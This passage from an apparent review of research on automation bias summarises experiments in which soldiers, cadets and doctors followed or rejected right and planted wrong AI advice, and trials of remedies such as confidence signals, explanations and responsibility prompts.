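The gap can widen when more civilians are at risk even if officers have no special dread of machines. Suppose an officer believes that a human analyst is right about a target 90% of the time and the machine 80% of the time. A strike will harm nearby civilians either way, but it achieves something only if the target is genuine. If the officer weighs that harm at 60% of the value of hitting a genuine target, a recommendation must be more than 60% likely to be right to justify a strike, and both are. If the expected harm rises to 85% of that value, only the analyst's recommendation is good enough, even though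 the officer thinks the machine is as accurate as before.

The extra information may have closed the gap by letting participants judge each target for themselves, so the source of the recommendation mattered less. *Black Box Warfare* favours this explanation and says the information led to more thoughtful evaluation. The added detail may instead have simply reassured people. Equal approval for human and machine intelligence does not show that participants approved the right strikes.

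Senior American officers also say they trust AI less when it is used to attack. Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 for *AI, trust, and the war room*. The officers imagined a large war against an equally strong enemy and rated their trust in a series of AI systems with randomly combined features. These included the system's purpose and precision, how much control people kept over it, how many civilians died and who regulated it. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets a researcher estimate how much each feature raises or lowers trust.

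On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust rose from 0.59 for moderately precise systems to 0.70 for the most precise. Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and they preferred systems that left people some control and came under international regulation. Lushenko argues that these findings contradict the claim that military personnel defer uncritically to machines. The findings are weak evidence against that claim, because the officers rated descriptions and never had to accept or reject a recommendation. An officer may prefer precise, closely supervised AI and still approve its recommendations without much thought at the end of a long shift.

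### Australian cadets deciding whether to shoot

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe an experiment at the Australian Defence Force Academy in which 81 trainee officers played a gunner protecting a patrol from 500 metres away. Each watched 12 filmed scenes of about 20 seconds, using a mouse to move a crosshair and fire. Their orders let them shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

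In one set of scenes, a person came out of a cabin and approached a member of the patrol, holding either a rifle or a camera. In the other set, a person walked past with a gun or a phone. The right decision was to shoot anyone with a weapon and nobody else. About a third of the scenes had true labels in the style of Athena AI, a commercial program that draws boxes around objects on a screen and names them. Another third had false labels, and the rest had none.

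The first 54 cadets saw clear footage, and the labels made no significant difference to their decisions. The researchers suspected that these cadets could see too well to need help, so they darkened and blurred the footage for another 27 cadets. The labels again made no significant difference. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports the shares of correct decisions.

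| | True labels | False labels | No labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear footage (54 cadets) | 78.6% | 75.9% | 78.2% |
| Blurred footage (27 cadets) | 69.4% | 72.2% | 66.7% |

Cadets who saw the blurred footage did best when the labels were false, presumably by chance. When asked afterwards, they were more likely than the first group to say the labels had affected them, but their decisions show no clear effect.

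The Australian experiment was too small to rule out an effect that would matter in war. With clear footage, each kind of label covered about 216 decisions, so the margin of error on the 2.7-point difference between true and false labels is roughly 8 points either way. With blurred footage it is about 12 points. Wrong advice misled the West Point cadets about 8% of the time, and the Australian experiment could well have missed an effect of that size, so the two results are compatible. Both found much less deference than Holbrook's experiment did, and an effect as large as Holbrook's would have been obvious even with 81 people.

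The cadets also had good reason to ignore the labels, because half were false and the researchers had warned that they might be. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. Ignoring a machine that is right half the time is calibrated trust, so the result is not evidence of how the same cadets would treat a program that was right 95% of the time. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues propose a further test with labels that are right 80% of the time.

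Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets preferred what they could see for themselves to second-hand information from an unfamiliar tool. This sometimes led them to the wrong decision. The camera had an unusual shape, and many cadets evidently took it for a weapon. According to the researchers' statistical model of the clear footage, cadets facing a person in military clothing with a false label decided correctly 94% of the time if the person held a rifle. If the person held the camera, they decided correctly only 32% of the time and shot the person in the remaining cases. With a true label, the model's coefficients imply correct decisions about the camera holder roughly 35% of the time, hardly any better.

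Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe the cadets as hesitant to pull the trigger, which is hard to reconcile with these estimates. Cadets also remained highly confident when their decisions were wrong. An accurate label could have prevented such mistakes, so Dobos and colleagues warn that soldiers may ignore useful AI as well as rely on it too much.

### Why soldiers deferred less than civilians

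How researchers count explains only part of the difference from the civilian experiments. In cases where participants initially disagreed with wrong advice, the young civilians in the aircraft task gave in about a third of the time and the cadets about a tenth, while Holbrook's participants gave in more than half the time. Military training cannot explain the gap between the two civilian groups, so much of the difference must come from the tasks.

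The most likely explanation is that people in the military experiments could see the evidence. West Point cadets could compare an aeroplane's visible features with a guide, and the Australians watched the person on the screen for up to 20 seconds. Holbrook's participants could check the robot's assessment only against their memory.

But Skitka's students could also check their aid, and they usually followed it anyway. They had to keep up a joystick task at the same time, whereas the cadets had nothing else to do. Being able to see the evidence seems to protect people from over-reliance only when they have attention to spare. A short deadline seems to do less harm than a competing task. In the aircraft experiment, cadets had only seconds to look but seldom followed wrong advice. The Australian cadets had no such deadline, and several found the scenes so slow that they felt no urgency.

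Participants also differed in what they learned about the machine's accuracy. Holbrook's participants never found out whether the robot was right, so no feedback changed their first impression of it. The Australian participants noticed mistakes in the labels within a few scenes. Skitka's aid was usually right, so students who followed it usually answered correctly. People seem to defer most to a machine that they have not yet seen fail, or that rarely fails.

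Being observed is a less convincing explanation, because both civilians and soldiers knew that researchers were recording their answers, though soldiers may have been more conscious of it. A commenter on Schneier on Security wondered whether the Israelis acted differently under scrutiny, given press reports that operators in Gaza had approved targets in as little as 20 seconds. Personnel who knew of those reports had a reason to show that they were careful.

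Something about the cadets themselves probably matters too, because they did better than civilians on the same task. It could be training, selection or greater skill at recognising aeroplanes. The cadets' practice scores were far higher, and people who are confident of an answer have less use for advice. The gap remained after the model adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

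### Fatigue, volume and missing options

None of these experiments reproduces long use of a machine that is nearly always right. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and the Australian session about 20, and participants made 10 or 12 decisions each. Shereshevsky gives the example of an AI system that generates 50 targets a day, compared with perhaps 100 a year from a process led by people. An officer reviewing that output would see more recommendations in a day than a cadet did in the whole experiment. People tend to over-rely most on consistently accurate machines, so the military results may better describe how soldiers treat an AI system in its first week than in its second year.

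Nobody in these experiments had a quota to meet either. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes reported checks of under a minute to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and tired analysts. An officer as sceptical as any of the cadets could still approve a bad target for lack of time to examine it. Kahn and colleagues also note that standing procedures may require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the fault lies with the commanders who wrote the procedures. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory, since an experiment on people working alone cannot detect it.

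The experiments also showed participants every case, whereas in war software may decide which cases a commander sees at all. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, imagines AI highlighting one building on a screen full of them while the aircraft overhead have only minutes of fuel left. A careful commander might correctly reject the highlighted building and still never look at the one next to it. The West Point design could not measure such omission errors, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

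## Experiments with doctors

Cadets seldom followed wrong advice when they could see the evidence for themselves. Radiologists can see the scan and have trained for years to read it, but in experiments they have still often followed wrong advice from software. Researchers disagree about how many of those mistakes the doctors would have made anyway, and about whether a colleague's wrong opinion would have misled them as badly.

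### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing breast images and deciding what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, but the system was fake. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

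| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last group had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that publishes the journal.

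The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, and nobody rated the images without a suggestion. The 60-point gap for inexperienced readers therefore combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If these readers would have scored 60% alone, right suggestions raised their score by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. If they would have scored 40%, the gain was 40 points and the loss was 20.

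The radiologists disagreed with about one in five of the correct suggestions, so they were not simply copying. If the table's figures hold for the last 40 images, inexperienced radiologists got about 62% of them right and very experienced ones about 71%. Copying every suggestion would have got 70% right.

These figures do not estimate how often software misleads radiologists at work. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the system was simulated, that it erred far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The rate in practice depends on how often a program errs and whether its errors are easy to see, and the researchers chose both in advance. Radiologists might be less watchful when errors are rarer, so adjusting the figures for the error rate alone would not produce a reliable estimate.

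*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested a program's own mistakes instead of planted ones. The program had done well on laboratory images of arm and hand bones, but it was right on only 12 of the 21 hospital examinations in the study. Its feedback generally made the 94 radiographers and students more accurate, except when the feedback was wrong or when students looked at images that showed an abnormality.

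Doctors can also be misled when software fails to flag a problem. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking experiment that, unlike Dratsch's, also tested readers without AI. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. With AI, they also looked at those cancers less often and for less time. This is a clear omission error, though the study had only ten readers and the researchers had chosen a set of cases with unusually many AI errors.

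### Wrong answers from a chatbot

Unlike mammography software, which marks a spot or gives a category, a chatbot gives a diagnosis with reasons in fluent prose. A 2025 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether doctors who knew about the weaknesses of chatbots would still be misled. It involved 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically.

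Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary reference works and could also read recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got versions with errors planted in three of the six cases. According to the trial's registry entry on MedPath, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should be able to identify them. Three physicians who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the answers on the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence given for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

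Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

The 14-point difference is an average over all six cases. If the group given flawed advice did as well as the other group on the three cases where its advice was sound, it scored an average of about 28 points lower on the other three. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

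Qazi's trial, like the mammography experiment, had no group that worked without AI. A separate trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, included one. Like Qazi's trial, it used AI-trained doctors, up to six cases and a 75-minute limit. Doctors who could consult a language model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The two trials had different participants and may have differed in difficulty, so their scores are only loosely comparable. But the doctors in Qazi's trial who saw flawed advice in half their cases still scored 73.3%, which suggests they may have done better than they would have with no chatbot.

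### Whether machines mislead more than colleagues do

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. On this view, Qazi's doctors might have done just as badly if a senior colleague had made the same errors, so the result would not be specific to machines. To settle this, an experimenter would need to give another group the same wrong advice under a human name. If that group did better than the group told the advice came from AI, the difference would be due to the AI label. A further group with no advice would show how much harm either source does.

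In an older experiment, *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at such images but have less training in them. Every X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, correct for six and wrong for two. Human experts had written all the advice, but to compare responses to AI and human sources, the researchers labelled it as the work of an AI system for some doctors and as the work of an experienced radiologist for others.

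Wrong advice made both radiologists and other doctors much less accurate, and labelling the advice as coming from AI made no significant difference to this. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors got the diagnosis wrong every time the advice was wrong. The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from AI, but they followed it about as much, so stated trust again did not predict behaviour.

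This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu only on the effect of the label, which was all that Gaube's experiment varied. Real software differs from a colleague in other ways. Gaube and colleagues note that doctors usually look at a case before asking a colleague, whereas software may give its answer first and so influence where they look. A program may also make errors that no radiologist would make. The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show how much harm the advice from either source did.

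Whether doctors over-rely on AI in particular or on advice from any source matters more for choosing a remedy than for patients, who can be harmed either way. If the source makes no difference, warning doctors only about AI will miss much of the problem, and getting them to form a view before they see any advice looks more promising.

### Gains from right advice and losses from wrong advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, measured both effects against clinicians' unaided diagnoses. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, with X-rays and test results, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Clinicians first judged two cases alone and were right 73.0% of the time. They then judged six more with predictions from an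 AI model, three from a standard version and three from one the researchers had made systematically biased.

The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 points and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. Clinicians misled by the biased model mostly diagnosed diseases that patients did not have, according to The Hospitalist. Clinicians always did the unaided cases first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison a little, but neither would explain why the two models had opposite effects.

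*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, September 2026) reports a test of an assistant that follows a consultation and displays possible diagnoses while the doctor is still asking questions. Thirteen Spanish family doctors each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, drawn from 40 deliberately hard cases. A computer decided at random whether the doctor could see the assistant's suggestions. The assistant ran either way, so the researchers also knew what it would have suggested when doctors worked alone.

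Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. They included the right one in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 65% without it. The doctors without it could not use any reference works, which makes the assistant look better than it would in ordinary practice. One author works for the company that makes the assistant.

When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestions put the same wrong diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Doctors who could not see the suggestions made the same mistake in 19 of 47 (40%), presumably because the symptoms that led to the assistant's error also misled them. At that rate, about 21 of the 29 mistakes would have happened anyway. That leaves about eight that might reflect over-reliance, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

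### The accuracy at which an aid stops helping

The counts published by Cusacovich and colleagues can also be used to calculate how often the doctor's first diagnosis was correct, if a doctor who matched a correct suggestion is counted as correct.

| | Doctor could not see the suggestions | Doctor could see the suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant was right | 47 of 73 (64.4%) | 73 of 89 (82.0%) |
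| Assistant was wrong | 14 of 47 (29.8%) | 6 of 51 (11.8%) |

Seeing the suggestions raised accuracy by 17.6 points when the assistant was right and lowered it by 18.0 points when it was wrong. Let r be the share of cases in which the assistant is right, G the gain in those cases and L the loss in the others. Overall accuracy then changes by rG − (1 − r)L, which is zero when

r = L / (G + L)

With these figures, the assistant has to be right more than about 51% of the time (18.0 / (17.6 + 18.0)) to raise accuracy overall. It was right in 162 of the 260 consultations, or 62%, so it raised accuracy by about 4 points. The estimate is rough because the loss is calculated from only 20 correct diagnoses.

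The margin disappears if, say, changing a doctor's correct diagnosis to a wrong one does twice as much harm as correcting a wrong one does good. The break-even point is then 36.0 / (17.6 + 36.0), or 67%, and the same assistant does more harm than good.

Jabbour's figures give a much higher threshold. For a gain of 2.9 points to offset a loss of 11.3, the model has to behave normally for about 80% of patients. The standard model also made mistakes and the biased one was sometimes right, so this isn't quite the same as being right 80% of the time.

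A doctor's own skill also affects the threshold, so a program that helps a trainee can make a specialist less accurate. Suppose a doctor is right 73% of the time and gives way in half of all disagreements, whether the software is right or wrong. If the doctor's errors are independent of the software's, right advice can help only in the 27% of cases the doctor would have got wrong, so it raises the doctor's accuracy by 13.5 percentage points. Wrong advice can mislead the doctor in the other 73% and lowers it by 36.5 points. To break even, the software must be right 36.5 / 50, or 73%, of the time, which is the doctor's own accuracy. This threshold stays the same however readily the doctor gives way, and falls only if the doctor gives way more often to right advice than to wrong.

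These sums treat the gain and loss as fixed, but doctors who come to trust a program will probably follow more of its advice, good and bad. A large trial in real clinics avoids this problem by measuring the net effect. Sánchez summarises the largest, a Swedish trial called MASAI, in which about 106,000 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or in the standard way, with each read twice. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the standard group, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers found between screenings, which include those missed earlier, were no more common (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76). MASAI can't show how often a wrong prompt misled a radiologist, but on balance the women in the AI group were better screened.

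### Who is most affected

Less experienced doctors are the most easily misled in nearly all of these experiments. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked at brain scans on which AI had wrongly marked some arteries as bulging. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as clear without the false marks, but only 7 with them. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as clear both times. A review by Jackson and colleagues likewise found that experts, and people more confident in their own ability, were less likely to follow wrong advice.

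Novices also gain the most when the advice is right. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) reports that a language model's list of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors recognise rare blood diseases but did not help specialists, and that biased lists removed much of the benefit. Keeping such tools away from trainees would therefore protect them from bad advice, but it would also withhold good advice from the group it helps most.

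The most extreme result for trainees rests on some of the weakest evidence. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 21 clinicians judge whether children were autistic, with and without software that highlights relevant behaviour in the children's records. Trainees were right 69% of the time when the software was right and 0% when it was wrong, but the published percentages imply that the 0% comes from just four decisions. Fully trained clinicians did better when the software was wrong (67%) than when it was right (56%), which suggests that chance strongly affects numbers this small.

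An assistant can both help and harm doctors more on hard cases. In the Spanish simulation, the assistant raised accuracy by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 on the easiest. This contrast is probably exaggerated, because Cusacovich and colleagues defined a hard case as one that doctors without the assistant had got wrong. Some cases will have ended up in the hardest group by chance, and doctors would have done better on them the next time even without help. In Gaube's experiment, wrong advice was especially harmful on X-rays where the problem lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, places that doctors are known to overlook.

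### Good advice that doctors reject

Doctors can also lose accuracy by ignoring machines. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 American physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression, but the researchers did not test either explanation.

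Doctors can be quite willing to change their minds when shown an AI's advice. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment*, showed 50 physicians a video of a patient with chest pain and asked four questions about treatment. At first, only 12% chose to send the patient to the emergency department, which was the right answer. After the physicians read GPT-4's recommendations or questioned it, their average scores rose by about 18 points. The experiment didn't test wrong advice, so we can't know from it whether the physicians used good judgement or merely complied.

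Rejecting good advice does more harm as models improve. According to Medical Economics, an essay published in *JAMA* in August 2026 argues that where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it is also better than doctors using AI. The Pakistani trial that compared doctors trained in AI with and without a language model fits this pattern, since the model alone outscored the doctors using it by 11.5 points. In the Spanish simulation, however, there was no significant difference between assisted doctors and the assistant alone.

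### Surgeons

Nearly all of these experiments test doctors who read images or written cases, and few comparable experiments exist for surgeons. An ordinary teleoperated robot gives no advice that an experimenter could falsify. Some software marks a nerve or the edge of a tumour on the surgeon's screen, but planting errors in those marks during a real operation would endanger the patient, so the experiment would have to use a simulator.

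The closest evidence comes from endoscopy, in which a doctor steers a camera through the body. Sánchez cites a trial of 685 patients in which software that flagged possible growths during colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found one from 40.4% to 54.8%. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) looked at individual decisions about Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and got the diagnosis wrong in 16% of cases, while correct suggestions turned a wrong diagnosis into a right one in only 8%. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first answer even though the AI agreed with it. This result is odd and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

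Surgeons may be more vulnerable than these endoscopists, because they have to keep operating while they decide whether to trust what the screen shows. The students in Skitka's experiment followed a faulty aid while a joystick task took up most of their attention, and operating may take up as much of a surgeon's. Nobody has tested this in surgery. Planting errors would be easier in ultrasound, but *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) notes that no experiment has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong AI suggestions during a live scan.

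## Experiments on ways to reduce over-reliance

A good remedy for over-reliance improves discrimination, the gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. A fall in over-reliance does not by itself show that a remedy works, because a hospital could end over-reliance on diagnostic software by switching the software off.

Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time and a program 85%, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, the program alone is right in 255 and the doctor alone in 105. Without any remedy for over-reliance, the doctor defers to the program in 80% of these disagreements.

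| | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 80% | 80% | 204 | 84 | 82.0% |
| Lower reliance overall | 40% | 40% | 102 | 42 | 76.0% |
| Better discrimination | 80% | 40% | 204 | 42 | 86.2% |

When the doctor relies less on the program overall, the program introduces half as many errors, but accuracy still falls by six points because the doctor also rejects more good advice. Many remedies seem to reduce reliance on good and bad advice alike. Raees and Papangelis found that several remedies they reviewed had a neutral or negative effect on appropriate reliance.

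### Warnings and confidence signals

An easy remedy is to warn people that the machine makes mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an online experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images with a language model's help. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words in the model's answers, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. All three reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the task, but they generally did not help people tell good advice from bad. In some conditions, participants became more confident after relying on the model inappropriately.

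A signal about the particular case should be more useful than a general warning. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a signal on 72 doctors with AI training, as a follow-up to their trial of flawed chatbot advice. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured light for each recommendation.

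According to the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models rated their confidence in each recommendation, and the average rating determined the colour of the signal shown to doctors. The signal was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green if it was 100%. Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

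If the score averages all six cases, it combines the signals' benefit when the advice was flawed with any harm when it was sound, since an orange or red light might lead a doctor to reject sound advice. The signals added about 15 points on the flawed cases if they did no harm on the three sound ones. If they lowered scores on the sound cases by 2 points, they added about 17 on the flawed ones, and they would then lower the average score with a model that made mistakes in fewer than about one case in ten.

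The signals may also work less well on mistakes a model makes on its own than on errors researchers plant in a text. A second model can often spot a planted error, but it may share the first model's misconceptions, and then the light could be green for a wrong diagnosis. The signals probably add little time, since sessions were planned to last about 75 minutes for both groups.

### Explanations

Designers often add explanations to help users judge a machine's advice. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research suggesting that explanations prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. An explanation that merely sounds convincing may make blind acceptance more likely. Jackson and colleagues likewise found that explanations can increase clinicians' trust in wrong recommendations.

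*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of presenting an AI's answer. *Nature Medicine* published the paper in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*. In the experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether skin marks in 12 photographs were melanomas or harmless moles. The AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. Some participants saw only its answer and how confident it was. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the answer, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model.

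| What the person saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | AI accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | 63% |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | 62% |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | 61% |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | 61% |

The last column applies the formula L / (G + L) from the experiments with doctors. The values hardly vary, which suggests that written explanations made people follow the AI more without making them much better at choosing when to follow it. People with written explanations still improved the most overall (7.7 points, against 4.8 for the answer alone), because the AI was usually right.

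The explanations were persuasive partly because the language model wrote them to support a separate program's classification of the photograph, whether or not that classification was correct. In one case the program misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and the explanation matched the mole's shape and colour to the warning signs of cancer. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, people without medical training found vague explanations more convincing.

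The researchers also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, naming skin conditions from photographs alone. Without AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that the AI's answer alone raised this by 25.8 points and a written explanation by 17.7, though the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Wrong answers from the AI barely changed the doctors' accuracy, whichever kind of explanation they saw.

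The doctors were right only 11.5% of the time, so bad advice could not lower their accuracy much. This weakens Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the doctors were resilient to it. Accuracy also misses some over-reliance, because a doctor who replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis gets the same score. A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence that expertise helps. The students did the same task and relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. Written explanations brought the doctors' confidence closer to their accuracy, which could help them decide when to ask a colleague.

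The form of an explanation also affects specialists' accuracy. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists were 7.2% more accurate when a language model set out its reasoning step by step than when it gave only an answer, and 9.7% more accurate than when it listed possible diagnoses. Step-by-step reasoning gives radiologists more to check against the scan than a list of diagnoses does.

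Explanations take time to read, and people don't always use them to catch errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors each answered 16 questions with help from a language model that cited its sources. The researchers didn't warn them that some answers and citations were wrong. The doctors became more accurate but also relied on wrong answers. The researchers left out questions with more than five cited passages because the passages would have taken too long to read, and doctors in a busy clinic would have even less time.

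### Rules about responsibility

Making people answer for their decisions might give them a reason to check a machine's advice. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested this in an online simulation with 96 Chinese doctors, 24 in each of four groups. Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases adapted from the national medical licensing examination, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons. Doctors could revise their diagnosis if it differed from GPT-5.2's.

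According to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026), the groups differed only in what they learned about responsibility.

| Group | What the doctors were told | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing specific about responsibility | 59.2% | 0.150 |
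| Full responsibility | The doctor alone is responsible for the final decision and its consequences | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | The doctor and the AI share responsibility equally | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | Responsibility cues, shown when the doctor and the AI disagreed, prompted the doctor to check and reconsider | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Doctors in the dynamic group were 12.5 points more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). The equal-responsibility group's lower score could be due to chance, but those doctors' confidence was clearly a poorer guide to their accuracy. Telling doctors that they were solely responsible made almost no difference.

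The equal and dynamic groups revised their diagnoses at similar rates, and more often than the other two groups. All four groups began with similar accuracy, so the dynamic group seems to have chosen better when to revise, which would be an improvement in discrimination. But Liu and Wu do not report how often GPT-5.2 was right, or how often doctors followed right and wrong advice. If GPT-5.2 was far more accurate than the doctors, a prompt to reconsider could have helped just by getting them to defer more, though that would make the equal group's low score harder to explain.

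The dynamic group's confidence also matched its accuracy surprisingly well, with an average gap of 0.04. A doctor who had a 72% chance of being right on each case, and was exactly 72% confident, would still have an average gap of about 0.11 over ten cases, because the number of correct answers varies by luck. To reach 0.04, doctors would have to know fairly reliably which of their individual answers were wrong.

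The whole session took about ten minutes, including a questionnaire, which leaves less than a minute per case. The prompts therefore added little time in the simulation, but the doctors can't have done much of the careful checking that might explain the benefit. Prompts that appear only when the doctor and the AI disagree also do nothing when both make the same mistake. Liu and Wu suggest that doctors may come to ignore the prompts after long use.

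An older experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave more support to accountability. *Computer Says No* (2021) cites their work to support the view that people who feel accountable for their decisions examine them more thoroughly, which reduces automation bias. It also suggests that contact with the people a decision affects might have a similar effect. Liu and Wu's doctors may have responded less to being told they were solely responsible because there was no patient and nobody was going to question them. In a real hospital, fear of blame could also make doctors defensive and lead them to reject correct advice.

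Another approach is to make it easier to disagree with a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help and corrected fewer of its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A hospital that asks doctors for a written justification only when they override the software would create the same obstacle. Removing that requirement saves time but also makes good advice easier to reject.

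### Deciding before seeing the advice

If doctors reach their own diagnosis first, the software cannot influence where they initially look. Xu and colleagues recommend this order, but their results support it only modestly. They assigned some participants to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, and others to see it from the start and later reconsider their answers with it hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups, differing by half a point among the public and two points among doctors.

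More participants appeared to defer completely to the AI when its answer came first. Among doctors who saw written explanations, the proportion rose by 19 percentage points. But Xu and colleagues counted participants as deferring completely if they got every case wrong that the AI got wrong, and each participant usually had only two or three such cases. A doctor who is right 11.5% of the time would get two out of two cases wrong 78% of the time, even without AI.

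Holbrook's participants also committed to an answer before hearing the robot's, and they still reversed more than half of their identifications when the robot disagreed. Deciding first preserves a person's own view but does not help much if they cannot check which view is right.

When the software can see the doctor's answer, having the doctor decide first may also make the software less useful. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested 70 clinicians with an AI system that gave its own diagnosis and then compared it with theirs. According to a summary by Everett, Bunning and Chen, clinicians were right 85% of the time when the AI went first, 82% when it went second, and 75% with traditional resources.

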